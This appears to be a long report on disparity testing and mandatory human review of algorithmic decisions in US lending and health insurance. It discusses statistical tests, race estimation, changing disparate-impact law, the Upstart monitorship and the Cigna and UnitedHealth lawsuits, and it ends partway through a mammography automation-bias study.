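The lender starts with an evidence score of 1. It multiplies the score by 0.58/0.50 = 1.16 whenever Group A's applicant is the approved one, and by 0.42/0.50 = 0.84 whenever Group B's applicant is. The lender holds its denials if the score reaches 20. If the groups have equal chances, the two multipliers are equally likely and average 1, so the expected score stays at 1. The chance that the score ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the lender checks it.

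If the gap is real, the score takes about 470 pairs on average to reach 20, because about half of the pairs don't count. A lender with 400 Group B applicants a week would get there in a little over a week, while one with 20 a week would need more than five months. A sequential test controls false alarms, but it still detects a real gap slowly when there are few applicants. A lender that compares three groups with Group A can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent by raising the limit to 60 for each comparison.

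### Estimating race from a name and address

All these calculations assume that the lender knows who belongs to each group. US mortgage lenders ask applicants about their race because Regulation B requires it, but the regulation generally forbids lenders from asking on other consumer loans. A credit card company therefore has to estimate race, often with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. It starts with the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to each group, then adjusts for where she lives:

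P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white, ignoring other groups for simplicity. Her neighbourhood contains 0.3 percent of the region's Black residents and 0.1 percent of its white residents. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 for Black and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for white, so the estimated probability that she is Black is 0.12/0.18, or 67 percent. If the lender classifies everyone with that estimate as Black, about one in three of those classifications will be wrong.

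Such errors can hide a disparity. Suppose a lender really approves 60 percent of white applicants and 45 percent of Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. If 30 percent of the people it classifies as Black are white, and 5 percent of those it classifies as white are Black, it will measure approval rates of about 59 percent for white applicants and 50 percent for Black applicants. The measured ratio is 0.84, so a floor of 0.80 doesn't trigger the hold that the true ratio would.

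That example assumes that the errors are unrelated to who gets approved, which may not be true in practice. The method is more likely to identify Black applicants who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If those applicants have lower incomes than Black applicants elsewhere, the lender may overestimate the gap.

Instead of assigning each person to one group, a lender can count this applicant as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one. This accounts for the uncertainty, but the same bias can remain. An ordinary z-test also treats the estimated groups as known, so its result will look more certain than it is. A lender should at least check whether its conclusion holds under a different method of estimating race, and repeat the analysis on its mortgage applicants, whose self-reported race it can compare with the estimates.

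### Colorado's draft test for life insurers

Colorado came close to writing thresholds like these into law. A 2021 statute, SB 21-169, addresses unfair discrimination by insurers that use outside consumer data and algorithms. In September 2023 the state's insurance regulator published a draft rule on how life insurers should test for this discrimination (Mayer Brown, *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers*, 2023).

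The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources* would have had insurers estimate race from first names, surnames and addresses, then test approvals and premiums for racial disparities. For approvals, insurers would have compared the rates for Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander applicants with the rate for white applicants. If a gap was statistically significant and at least five percentage points wide, the insurer would have had to test further to find which variables contributed to it.

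The large lender's eight-point gap would meet both conditions, even though it passes the four-fifths rule. The small lender's 15-point gap would not, because it isn't statistically significant. But a threshold in percentage points can miss a large relative disparity when approval rates are low. If an insurer approves 10 percent of one group and 7 percent of another, the ratio of 0.70 fails the four-fifths rule, but the three-point gap would require no further testing.

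Further testing under the draft meant investigating the model. The insurer didn't have to hold any decisions, so an applicant refused because of a faulty variable would still have received the refusal. An insurer could choose to use the same thresholds to hold decisions before issuing them.

The regulator didn't adopt the draft on its original schedule. It issued a bulletin after life insurers asked how to describe their testing in annual reports when no rule specified the tests. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that a later version excuses life, car and health insurers from describing their tests until the state adopts testing rules for their line of business. The rest of the governance regulation still applies to them. Colorado's five-point threshold is therefore a useful model for an internal policy, but not a legal standard.

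### The Upstart monitorship

The most detailed public record of disparity testing in US consumer lending concerns Upstart, which uses a machine learning model to assess personal loan applicants. Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine the model. The firm asked whether the model had an adverse impact on any protected group and, if so, whether a less discriminatory alternative could match its accuracy.

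Relman Colfax (2024) found no quantitative evidence that the model's variables acted as close proxies for race or other protected characteristics. But it found lower approval rates for Black applicants, and it identified another model that would probably have been viable and reduced the gap. A lender's model can therefore pass a check for proxies and still produce a disparity that the lender could reduce.

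The monitor also used a size threshold, which it called practical significance. In its final report, the monitor found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but none large enough to warrant further review. The public announcement, Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024), said that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities". An institution that uses a size threshold should also report the gaps below it, or readers will think there were none.

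Timing was a more serious problem. By the time the monitor had finished analysing one version of the model for its third report (September 2022), Upstart had replaced it. The monitor couldn't sensibly recommend an alternative to a model no longer in use, so it recommended that Upstart apply the tests to its current model and to future updates. The monitorship ended at an impasse in March 2024, although Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations.

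This is a strong argument for testing a model before its release. Testing it afterwards may take longer than the model stays in use, and every applicant in that period gets a decision from the untested version. A 2020 CFPB letter partly provided for earlier testing by requiring Upstart to notify the agency before making significant model changes, test periodically for adverse impact, and compare the model's accuracy across groups. The notice requirement gave someone outside the company a chance to object, though it wasn't the same as requiring approval. The CFPB ended the arrangement in June 2022 at the request of Upstart, which wanted to change its model without waiting for the agency's review.

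### Tools used in patient care

US hospitals, clinics and health insurers have a broader duty with no numerical threshold. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as AI. Since May 2025 the rule has also required these organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs and to reduce the risk that using those tools leads to discrimination.

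*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights to these organisations, lists possible reasonable efforts, such as having qualified staff review a tool's decisions and override those that may be discriminatory. The rule doesn't require that or any other particular step, and a large hospital is expected to do more than a small practice.

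The letter suggests testing, before a tool is used, whether its output changes with a patient's recorded race, sex, age or disability. A hospital could run the same record twice and change only the recorded race. This would have exposed an older equation for kidney function that gave different results for patients whom doctors recorded as Black, which led to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists. The test doesn't require approval rates or a large sample, and the hospital can hold the tool until someone explains or removes any difference.

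The same test would miss the letter's other main example, pulse oximeters, which can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin even though nobody enters the patient's race. A hospital would find that problem only by comparing readings with actual oxygen levels across groups. So it needs to compare outcomes as well as inputs, even though the specific duty to identify risky tools depends on inputs.

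The rule's provision on these decision tools, section 92.210, remains in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that treated gender-identity discrimination as sex discrimination. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected sections, which don't include section 92.210, and HHS said the other provisions still apply.

Around the time the duties took effect, the American College of Radiology warned that a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance had made the department's enforcement intentions less clear. A hospital should comply with section 92.210, but it probably can't expect regulators to tell it how large a disparity is acceptable.

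### What remains of disparate-impact law

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Under a disparate-impact rule, an institution can be liable for a neutral practice that disproportionately harms one group, even if nobody intended the harm. Lenders built much of their disparity testing around disparate-impact liability, which the federal government has spent the past year removing.

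In credit, the CFPB's new rule removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July 2026. According to KPMG (2026), the agency reasons that discrimination "on the basis of" a characteristic doesn't refer to an action's effects. The rule determines how the CFPB will enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but borrowers can also sue under the act. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the agency.

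In health, HHS removed disparate-impact liability in July 2026 from its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change affects only Title VI and that the Fair Housing Act still recognises disparate impact. Mortgage lenders therefore still have a legal reason to test for it, though credit card companies have lost a federal one.

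Courts have not settled whether patients can bring disparate-impact claims under Section 1557. People with HIV argued that a health plan discriminated against them by requiring them to get their drugs by mail, which deprived them of privacy and contact with a pharmacist. Their case reached the Supreme Court, which dismissed it without answering the question (CHLPI, 2025). The Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that Section 1557 follows the disparate-impact model. HHS's new reading of Title VI will make that harder to establish for race, because Section 1557's protection against race discrimination comes from Title VI.

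State law can still require more. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted rules that recognise disparate-impact claims in lending under its civil rights law. In July 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest after alleging that it had failed to test its underwriting model for disparate impact. Colorado's insurance statute also remains, although its testing rules don't yet exist. A national lender that stopped testing because of the CFPB's rule would take a considerable risk in these states.

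Disparities also remain relevant to claims of intentional discrimination, and HHS says it will still consider them alongside other evidence when it investigates intent. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule* notes that in July 2025 the attorney general advised recipients of federal money to evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Five months later, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules. The two positions are in tension, but neither makes it unlawful to measure a disparity.

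### The risk of routing people by race

An institution runs a much greater legal risk if it uses race to decide who gets a review. Suppose a lender finds a low ratio for Black applicants and sends only their proposed denials to a credit officer. A white applicant with the same score and debts would be refused without review. That is plainly disparate treatment, and the lender's good intentions probably wouldn't excuse it.

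Relying on estimates of race makes the practice worse. The lender would select applicants for review by guessing their race from their names and addresses, so some Black applicants would miss the review because the software misclassified them as white. A review also might not help those who got one, since credit officers can be biased too.

Regulation B allows special purpose credit programmes for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit, and some lenders used race or sex to decide who qualified. The CFPB's rule now bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics in this way, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). These lenders therefore probably can't justify a race-based review channel by calling it a special purpose credit programme.

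Disability calls for a different approach. One of the HHS letter's examples is a triage flowchart that screens out disabled patients without individually assessing their health. Skipping that assessment may itself be discriminatory, so a hospital has good reason to send such a patient's case to a clinician.

A hold that covers every proposed denial, regardless of race, is much safer than a race-based review. The analysts who calculate the ratio need estimates of race, but the officers who read the files don't need them and shouldn't see them. Any correction should also apply to everyone affected. If a payroll feed has lost income data, the lender should rescore every applicant whose data was lost, including those from Group A.

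Even a neutral hold could create legal trouble if the lender discards a set of decisions only because of their racial pattern. The closest precedent is an employment case, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Courts might not apply the same reasoning to lending. If they do, a lender covered only by Regulation B will find that justification harder to use now that the CFPB has removed disparate impact from the regulation.

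The firefighters had already taken the exams and were counting on the results, which weakened the city's position. A bank that tests a new scorecard on last year's applications can change it before release without taking anything away from anyone. For a weekly batch of decisions, the bank should set its thresholds in advance and end the hold once it has identified and corrected an error, or found none within the time allowed. It shouldn't keep changing decisions until the ratio reaches 0.80.

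## Does sending cases to a person make outcomes fairer?

A lender that reviews every proposed denial, regardless of race, avoids the most obvious kind of unequal treatment. Many review triggers are more selective and can affect groups differently even without using race. The software may refer applicants from one group more often, and loan officers may then judge the groups differently. An institution should measure these two effects separately because one can hide the other.

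### Who gets referred

Suppose a bank refers applicants to an officer when their predicted default probability is between 5.4 and 32.8 percent, which is the review band for an officer who is right 80 percent of the time. The bank has 800 applicants from Group A and 200 from Group B, and many in Group B have little credit history. In both groups, half the applicants have a 5 percent chance of default and half have a 35 percent chance.

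If an applicant's file is full enough, the model can tell which half she belongs to, and the bank decides automatically. If the file is thin, the model predicts the average, 20 percent, and the bank refers her. Suppose the files are full enough for 80 percent of Group A but only 40 percent of Group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Referred to an officer | 160 (20%) | 120 (60%) |
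| Approved if nobody reviews | 320 (40%) | 40 (20%) |
| Approved with review | 429 (54%) | 122 (61%) |

Group B makes up a fifth of the applicants but 43 percent of the reviews. If a review takes five days and an automatic decision takes seconds, Group A waits one day on average and Group B waits three. Group B waits longer only because its files contain less information. The bank applies the same limits to everyone, the model is calibrated for both groups, and both groups default equally often.

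But Group B also gains more from review. Without an officer, the bank would refuse everyone at 20 percent, because its cutoff is 13 percent. The officer approves 68 of every 100 referred applicants. This assumes she is as accurate on thin files as on full ones, which is optimistic if she has only the file the model used. If she approved 40 of every 100 referred applicants from Group B, the group's overall approval rate would be 44 percent, ten points below Group A's.

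Referral may help a borrower with little credit history get a loan, but in health insurance, where only a clinician can refuse a request, it often makes outcomes less fair. Suppose the software approves 88 percent of 1,000 justified requests from patients with common conditions and 60 percent of 1,000 from patients with rare ones. If clinicians wrongly refuse one in ten of the rest, they will refuse 12 patients with common conditions and 40 with rare ones. These patients would have done better if the software had approved their requests.

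### Groups the model gets confidently wrong

A confidence threshold can also give a group too little review if the model is often confident but wrong about its members. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues documented this problem in image and language models in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020). They let models abstain on uncertain cases in five datasets and measured accuracy on the remaining cases. Average accuracy rose in all five, but accuracy for the group where it was lowest rose less than for the others, and sometimes fell.

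In one task, a model judged whether one sentence followed from another. When it answered only the half of the cases it was most confident about, its accuracy rose from 65 to 75 percent on the worst-served group and from 77 to 95 percent on the next-worst group, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. In a task about hair colour in photographs, abstaining more often made the model less accurate on the worst-served group, because its most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong.

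The medical example concerned fluid around the lungs, which doctors often drain with a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid, and then miss the fluid in patients who have no tube. Those patients matter most, since they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. Abstention didn't reliably help this group, as the model's accuracy for them rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

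Jones and colleagues got better results when they first trained models to be about equally accurate for every group. Letting the models abstain then improved accuracy for every group. But this training requires knowing which group each person belongs to, and US lenders generally can't ask applicants about race except for mortgages.

The groups in this study were mostly combinations of a correct answer and a misleading clue, such as fluid without a tube, rather than races or sexes. The researchers measured only the cases that the models decided themselves, so the results don't show how well people would have judged the rest. The models are old now, but the study still suggests that a lender or hospital could usefully compare error rates across groups among the cases that nobody reviews, instead of looking only at who gets referred.

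### Hiding the prediction or adding a warning

An institution that sends uncertain cases to a reviewer has to decide whether to show her the model's prediction. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) compares two policies. Under selective abstention, the software withholds the prediction if its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and the reviewer decides without it. Under selective friction, she sees the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain, which is meant to slow her down. The paper's 2026 revision analyses two hypothetical cases under UK law, a consumer loan and a prediction of reoffending, and includes no experiments.

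In the loan case, a warning that a prediction is uncertain can fail in two ways. The lender may accept a prediction of default anyway, so any bias in the model affects the applicant. Or the model may lean towards approval, and the lender may refuse because of the warning. Sargeant and colleagues find the second outcome more troubling, because the model alone would have approved the loan. A lender can also use the warning well, by approving someone with little credit history after learning something the model didn't have, but the researchers doubt that this will happen reliably.

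The UK's Equality Act 2010 bans direct discrimination, which roughly corresponds to disparate treatment in US law. The researchers think an uncertainty threshold probably isn't direct discrimination, because uncertainty also depends on the quality of the data and the fit of the model. Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, is the greater risk. If a rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, an institution can defend it only by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

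Sargeant and colleagues argue that sending a group's cases more often into a slower and less consistent process puts that group at a disadvantage, which the lender would have to justify. The lender would need to show that abstention reduces mistaken refusals and that a less harmful measure, such as recalibrating the model or adding a warning, wouldn't be enough. The first version of the paper concluded that selective abstention was "not a lawful solution". The revision says that the lender faces a substantial burden of proof, which is easier to defend.

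The researchers prefer warnings partly because they keep everyone in the same process. That advantage largely disappears under a mandatory trigger. They assume that a person decides every case, but a bank with a review band already puts referred applicants through a different process from everyone else, whether or not the officer sees the score. In the bank example, it is also less clear that Group B is disadvantaged, because it waits longer but gets three times as many loans as it would from the software alone. A court would have to decide whether to compare Group B's treatment with Group A's or with its treatment under full automation.

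UK data protection law gives lenders an incentive to involve a person meaningfully in decisions because, as Sargeant and colleagues point out, doing so lets them avoid the safeguards for automated decisions. However, that person's discretion may increase the risk of indirect discrimination.

### A lopsided set of cases

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested whether the mix of referred cases affects how well people judge them. They began with three methods for choosing which cases to refer. In one task, software checked chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and only 3.2 percent of the training images had the rarer answer. When the methods referred about 10 percent of all images, they referred 38 to 48 percent of those with the rarer answer.

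The researchers then removed training examples of one class from other datasets, and the methods referred more of that class. In a dataset of galaxy photographs, the class's share of referred images rose from about half to about 90 percent with two methods, and from 46 to 67 percent with the third. A lender might see something similar if its model had trained on few self-employed borrowers and many then applied.

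For the second part of the study, the researchers recruited 300 people online and kept the results of 226. Each participant sorted 150 galaxy images that one of the methods had referred, deciding whether each galaxy was smooth. One group saw equal numbers of smooth and non-smooth galaxies, and the rest saw a 90 to 10 split in one direction or the other. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

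People did worse on whichever kind of galaxy was more common. They classified 62 percent of smooth galaxies correctly when nine in ten galaxies were smooth, 72 percent when half were, and 79 percent when one in ten was. This is probably because people expect a mixture of answers and start to doubt themselves after giving the same one many times. In the uneven sets, participants who switched answers after a long run of the same one were more often wrong, which fits this explanation, though the researchers treat that analysis as exploratory.

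The evidence that lopsided sets made people less accurate overall is weaker. Average accuracy was 75 percent with the balanced set and about 65 percent with the lopsided ones, but the effect of the set by itself wasn't statistically significant. The averages fell largely because the lopsided sets contained more of the galaxies that people got wrong.

If credit officers behaved the same way, the extra errors could fall on a group that the software refers often. Suppose 90 of 100 referred applicants with little credit history would repay. If an officer's accuracy on those 90 fell from 72 to 62 percent, the officer would wrongly refuse nine more of them. The study shows that referral can change human accuracy, but its participants were members of the public looking at galaxies, and it didn't involve race or any other demographic group. It therefore doesn't show that loan officers will refuse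 more people from minorities.

Studies of visual search cited by Pesenti and colleagues have found the opposite bias. Airport screeners and radiologists reading mammograms tend to miss very rare targets. A reviewer who sees mostly good applications might therefore refuse too many of them out of suspicion, or overlook the few bad ones. The researchers suggest warning reviewers that the mix may be uneven. An institution could also add some ordinary cases to make the mix more balanced, though this would take more of reviewers' time.

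### When banks automated their loan processing

The strongest evidence here on how people treat different groups comes from lending, and it favours automation. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) studied the Paycheck Protection Program (PPP), through which the US government supported small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans, but the government guaranteed them in full and set the loan size as a fixed multiple of payroll, so lenders couldn't justify refusing a business on the grounds that it might default. They were also overwhelmed with applications and had to choose whom to serve first.

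The researchers estimated owners' race from names and locations for 4.2 million loans. Black-owned businesses received 26.5 percent of the loans made by fintech lenders, the online companies with the most automated systems. They received 6.2 percent of those made by the four largest banks and 3.3 percent of those made by small banks. These differences don't show that bankers were biased, because fintech lenders also made smaller loans and reached places with few bank branches. Black-owned businesses were 40 percentage points more likely than others to have borrowed from a fintech lender before the researchers accounted for such factors, and 12.1 points more likely afterwards.

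Two other comparisons are more convincing. During the programme, some smaller banks automated their loan processing by handing it to a software company. The share of their loans that went to Black-owned businesses had been 4.4 percent, and it rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that didn't automate. After the researchers accounted for business size, location and type, the increase was still 4.3 points, so the share nearly doubled.

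The other comparison used about 280,000 applications that Lendio, an online marketplace, had assigned to lenders almost at random, so applicants couldn't choose their lender. Black-owned businesses were as likely as others to get a loan from a fintech lender, but 3.9 percentage points less likely to get one from a conventional lender. When Lendio sent their application to a conventional lender, they were also 5.8 percentage points more likely to end up with no PPP loan from any lender.

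Automation helped Black-owned businesses more in places with stronger anti-Black attitudes, which supports the researchers' view that automation left less room for prejudice. They measured these attitudes in six ways, including racist Google searches and tests of implicit bias. The paper discloses that one researcher works for Ocrolus, a company that processes financial documents and supplied some of the data.

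The study shows that human discretion can do harm even over something as simple as which applications to process, particularly when staff are short of time. It can't show whether software judges default risk more fairly than people do, because PPP lenders didn't have to judge that risk. The banks automated tasks such as checking payroll records. The study also didn't test a rule that an officer review a model's proposed denials.

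In mortgage lending, by contrast, removing human bias would have closed only a small part of the racial gap in denials in 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied about 18 percent of Black applicants in those years, more than twice the rate for white applicants. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, attributes most of the racial gaps in lenders' denials to measurable risk factors such as credit scores and debt. After accounting for those factors, a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points remained, at least partly because of risks the researchers couldn't observe directly. Government underwriting software that didn't use race also approved minority applicants less often.

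Hospitals and health insurers have reason to be careful about applying these results. The X-ray studies examined how software chooses which images to refer, and neither measured how clinicians treated the referred patients. A bank employee checking payroll records also had little to add to what software could find, whereas a physician may notice something in the chart that changes the decision. The credit studies give insurers good reason to compare reviewers' decisions across groups, but they don't show that patients would be better off without a clinician's review.

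### The lenders' case for consistency

AFSA, the consumer credit trade association, opposed Colorado's draft standard for human review on fair lending grounds. A lender can test a model for disparate impact, monitor it, and apply it consistently to similar applicants. AFSA called that consistency "itself a fair lending safeguard". Colorado's law requires a reviewer who doesn't default to the system's output. AFSA equated this requirement with unstructured human discretion, a known source of unequal treatment. It warned that routinely overriding tested models would make decisions less consistent and harder to audit.

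AFSA has a point about testing, because an officer's judgment is harder to test in advance than a model and may vary from week to week. The PPP results also support AFSA's concern about discretion.

However, a model can be consistent and still serve one group badly. In the bank example, 80 percent of each group would repay. Without review, the model would approve 304 of the 640 good borrowers in Group A, or 48 percent, but only 38 of the 160 in Group B, or 24 percent. It treats applicants with the same data alike, but it has less data on Group B. Consistency also doesn't correct false data, so the applicant whose file contains someone else's debts would be refused every time she applied.

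The best remedy for thin credit files may be better data rather than a human reviewer. AFSA mentions models that use cash flow to offer a first credit card to someone with little credit history. If bank statements let the model judge the credit risk of more people in Group B, the bank could approve more good borrowers immediately and refer fewer people. It would still need another way to handle applicants whose bank records are missing or wrong.

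AFSA's preferred alternative, reconsideration on request after a denial, doesn't avoid human discretion either. It also makes outcomes depend on who asks. Suppose 20 percent of denied applicants in one group request reconsideration and 10 percent in another, and officers reverse half of the decisions they reconsider in each group. They would reverse ten of every 100 denials in the first group and five in the second, despite treating both groups' requests equally. Requiring review of every denial in a band avoids this difference, but the results still depend on officers' discretion.

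### Structured review

A reviewer can be independent of the model and still have limited discretion. In structured review, the lender decides in advance what officers must look for and what standard they must apply, and the officers judge whether the evidence meets it. HUD's manual underwriting rules, which set debt limits and list compensating factors, already work roughly this way.

For applicants with little credit history, the bank might require the officer to confirm that each debt belongs to the applicant, ask for 12 months of rent records and bank statements, and compare the money left over each month with the proposed loan payment. She would ask everyone for the same documents. To refuse someone who met the standard, she would have to record a specific reason and get a second officer to agree. Sargeant and colleagues similarly recommend recording whether and why a reviewer agreed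 with the model, though they say researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions.

Some in the industry accept that people should have a role in these decisions. The American Fintech Council, a trade group, wrote in a letter on Colorado's SB 26-189 that financial institutions already use human review in credit decisions and should remain able to examine outcomes and intervene. It wanted oversight to be technically feasible and suggested that legislators might need to clarify when review on request is commercially reasonable.

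The bank can also make its officers easier to audit by assigning referred files to them at random. If one officer approves 70 percent of several hundred files and another approves 50 percent, the difference is probably due to the officers, because random assignment gave them similar applicants. The bank can then read a sample of both officers' files to see who is applying the standard correctly. Officers should take files in order of arrival, because discretion over whom to serve first was one way prejudice could affect PPP lending.

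If the review form is too rigid, it becomes a second scorecard, and the officer can't respond to circumstances its designers didn't expect. The form also has to collect information that the model lacks. An officer who only rereads the same credit report has no more information about an applicant with little credit history than the model had, and the applicant may wait five days for the same refusal.

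## Do required reviewers catch the model's mistakes?

Required reviewers catch some of a model's mistakes, but experiments suggest that they miss many, and that wrong advice from the model can lead them into errors they would otherwise avoid. There is also a more basic doubt about whether human reviewers make the decisions at all. In two US lawsuits, patients say software made the denials, while the insurers say physicians were responsible for them.

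### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", is software that Cigna uses to check bills for treatment that patients have already had. It checks whether the diagnosis code on the bill is on a list of those that justify the test or procedure. Cigna pays the claim if it is and sends it to one of its doctors if it isn't.

Internal records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per claim, the work would have taken 50,000 hours, or about 150 doctors working full time for those two months. Former employees said doctors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

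Cigna told ProPublica it was "incorrect" to say that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them, but didn't answer detailed questions about the numbers. In a later statement, Cigna said it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that the software automatically approved 94 percent of the claims it checked, and that medical directors reviewed claims whose codes didn't match. It also said patients weren't denied care, because they had already received it, and that doctors could resubmit a claim with a corrected code.

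Cigna's reply could be mostly true and still not answer the complaint. If 300,000 denials were 6 percent of the claims PxDx checked, it checked five million, but the 94 percent approval rate doesn't measure how carefully doctors examined the claims they denied. Cigna also insists that PxDx isn't an algorithm, but in its answer to the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The dispute is about what the doctor did after PxDx found a mismatch, whatever the software is called.

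The length of the review matters because a full review can cost more than a denial saves. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small claims without checking them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A full review would have cost more than that, so Cigna would probably have gone on paying for the test if it had had to review each file properly.

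Alan Muney, who led the team that built the system, defends it as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna was entitled to refuse. That may be right for many claims, but Cigna also wrongly refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician. He appealed, which Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to do. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. An independent reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test.

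No court has yet decided whether Cigna's reviews were adequate. A federal judge in California dismissed three plaintiffs after a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx hadn't been used to deny their claims, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The judge let others continue to allege that Cigna breached its duties to plan members and violated California's unfair competition law, as the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025) records. The plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of three million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). Both sides proposed that Cigna respond in January 2027, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

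### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate, among other things, how long the patient will stay in a skilled nursing facility. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth alleges that the company used the tool "in place of real medical professionals" to override treating doctors, even though it knew the tool had a 90 percent error rate. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care.

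According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, the 90 percent figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, not an error rate. The article adds that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, according to the complaint. As with Medicare Advantage, the error rate among denials that weren't appealed is unknown.

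UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two kinds of reviewer. Care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve a longer stay but can't refuse one. If a coordinator isn't sure the patient still qualifies, one of about 122 physician medical directors examines the case and decides it on Medicare's criteria, without relying on nH Predict.

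Even by UnitedHealth's account, the forecast can affect who faces a denial, because coordinators use it to help decide when to review each patient's stay. If each review had a 5 percent chance of wrongly ending coverage, a patient reviewed three times would face a 14 percent risk (1 − 0.95³), even if no physician ever saw the forecast. The company says that coordinators are ultimately responsible for the schedule and set it using their clinical judgment.

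Sources disagree about how free coordinators are to depart from the predicted length of stay. The news site STAT reported that naviHealth set employees a goal of keeping stays within 1 percent of the prediction, according to Healthcare Finance News. For a 20-day stay that is about five hours, so the goal presumably applied to an average across many patients. Even so, it would give coordinators a reason to refer patients to a physician as their predicted discharge date approached.

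A Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. The software may have contributed, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, which could explain some of the increase.

The court has narrowed the case to whether UnitedHealth broke its contract, because its insurance documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required the company to hand over documents on the tool's design goals, its oversight and staff performance targets, but not its source code. The order left open whether nH Predict makes coverage determinations. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs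 until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and set a trial-ready date of about 6 December 2027.

### What wrong advice does to clinicians

The lawsuits may eventually show what these insurers' reviewers did, but not how well a conscientious reviewer would have caught the model's mistakes. Researchers can test that in experiments by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had chosen but presented as coming from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

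| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

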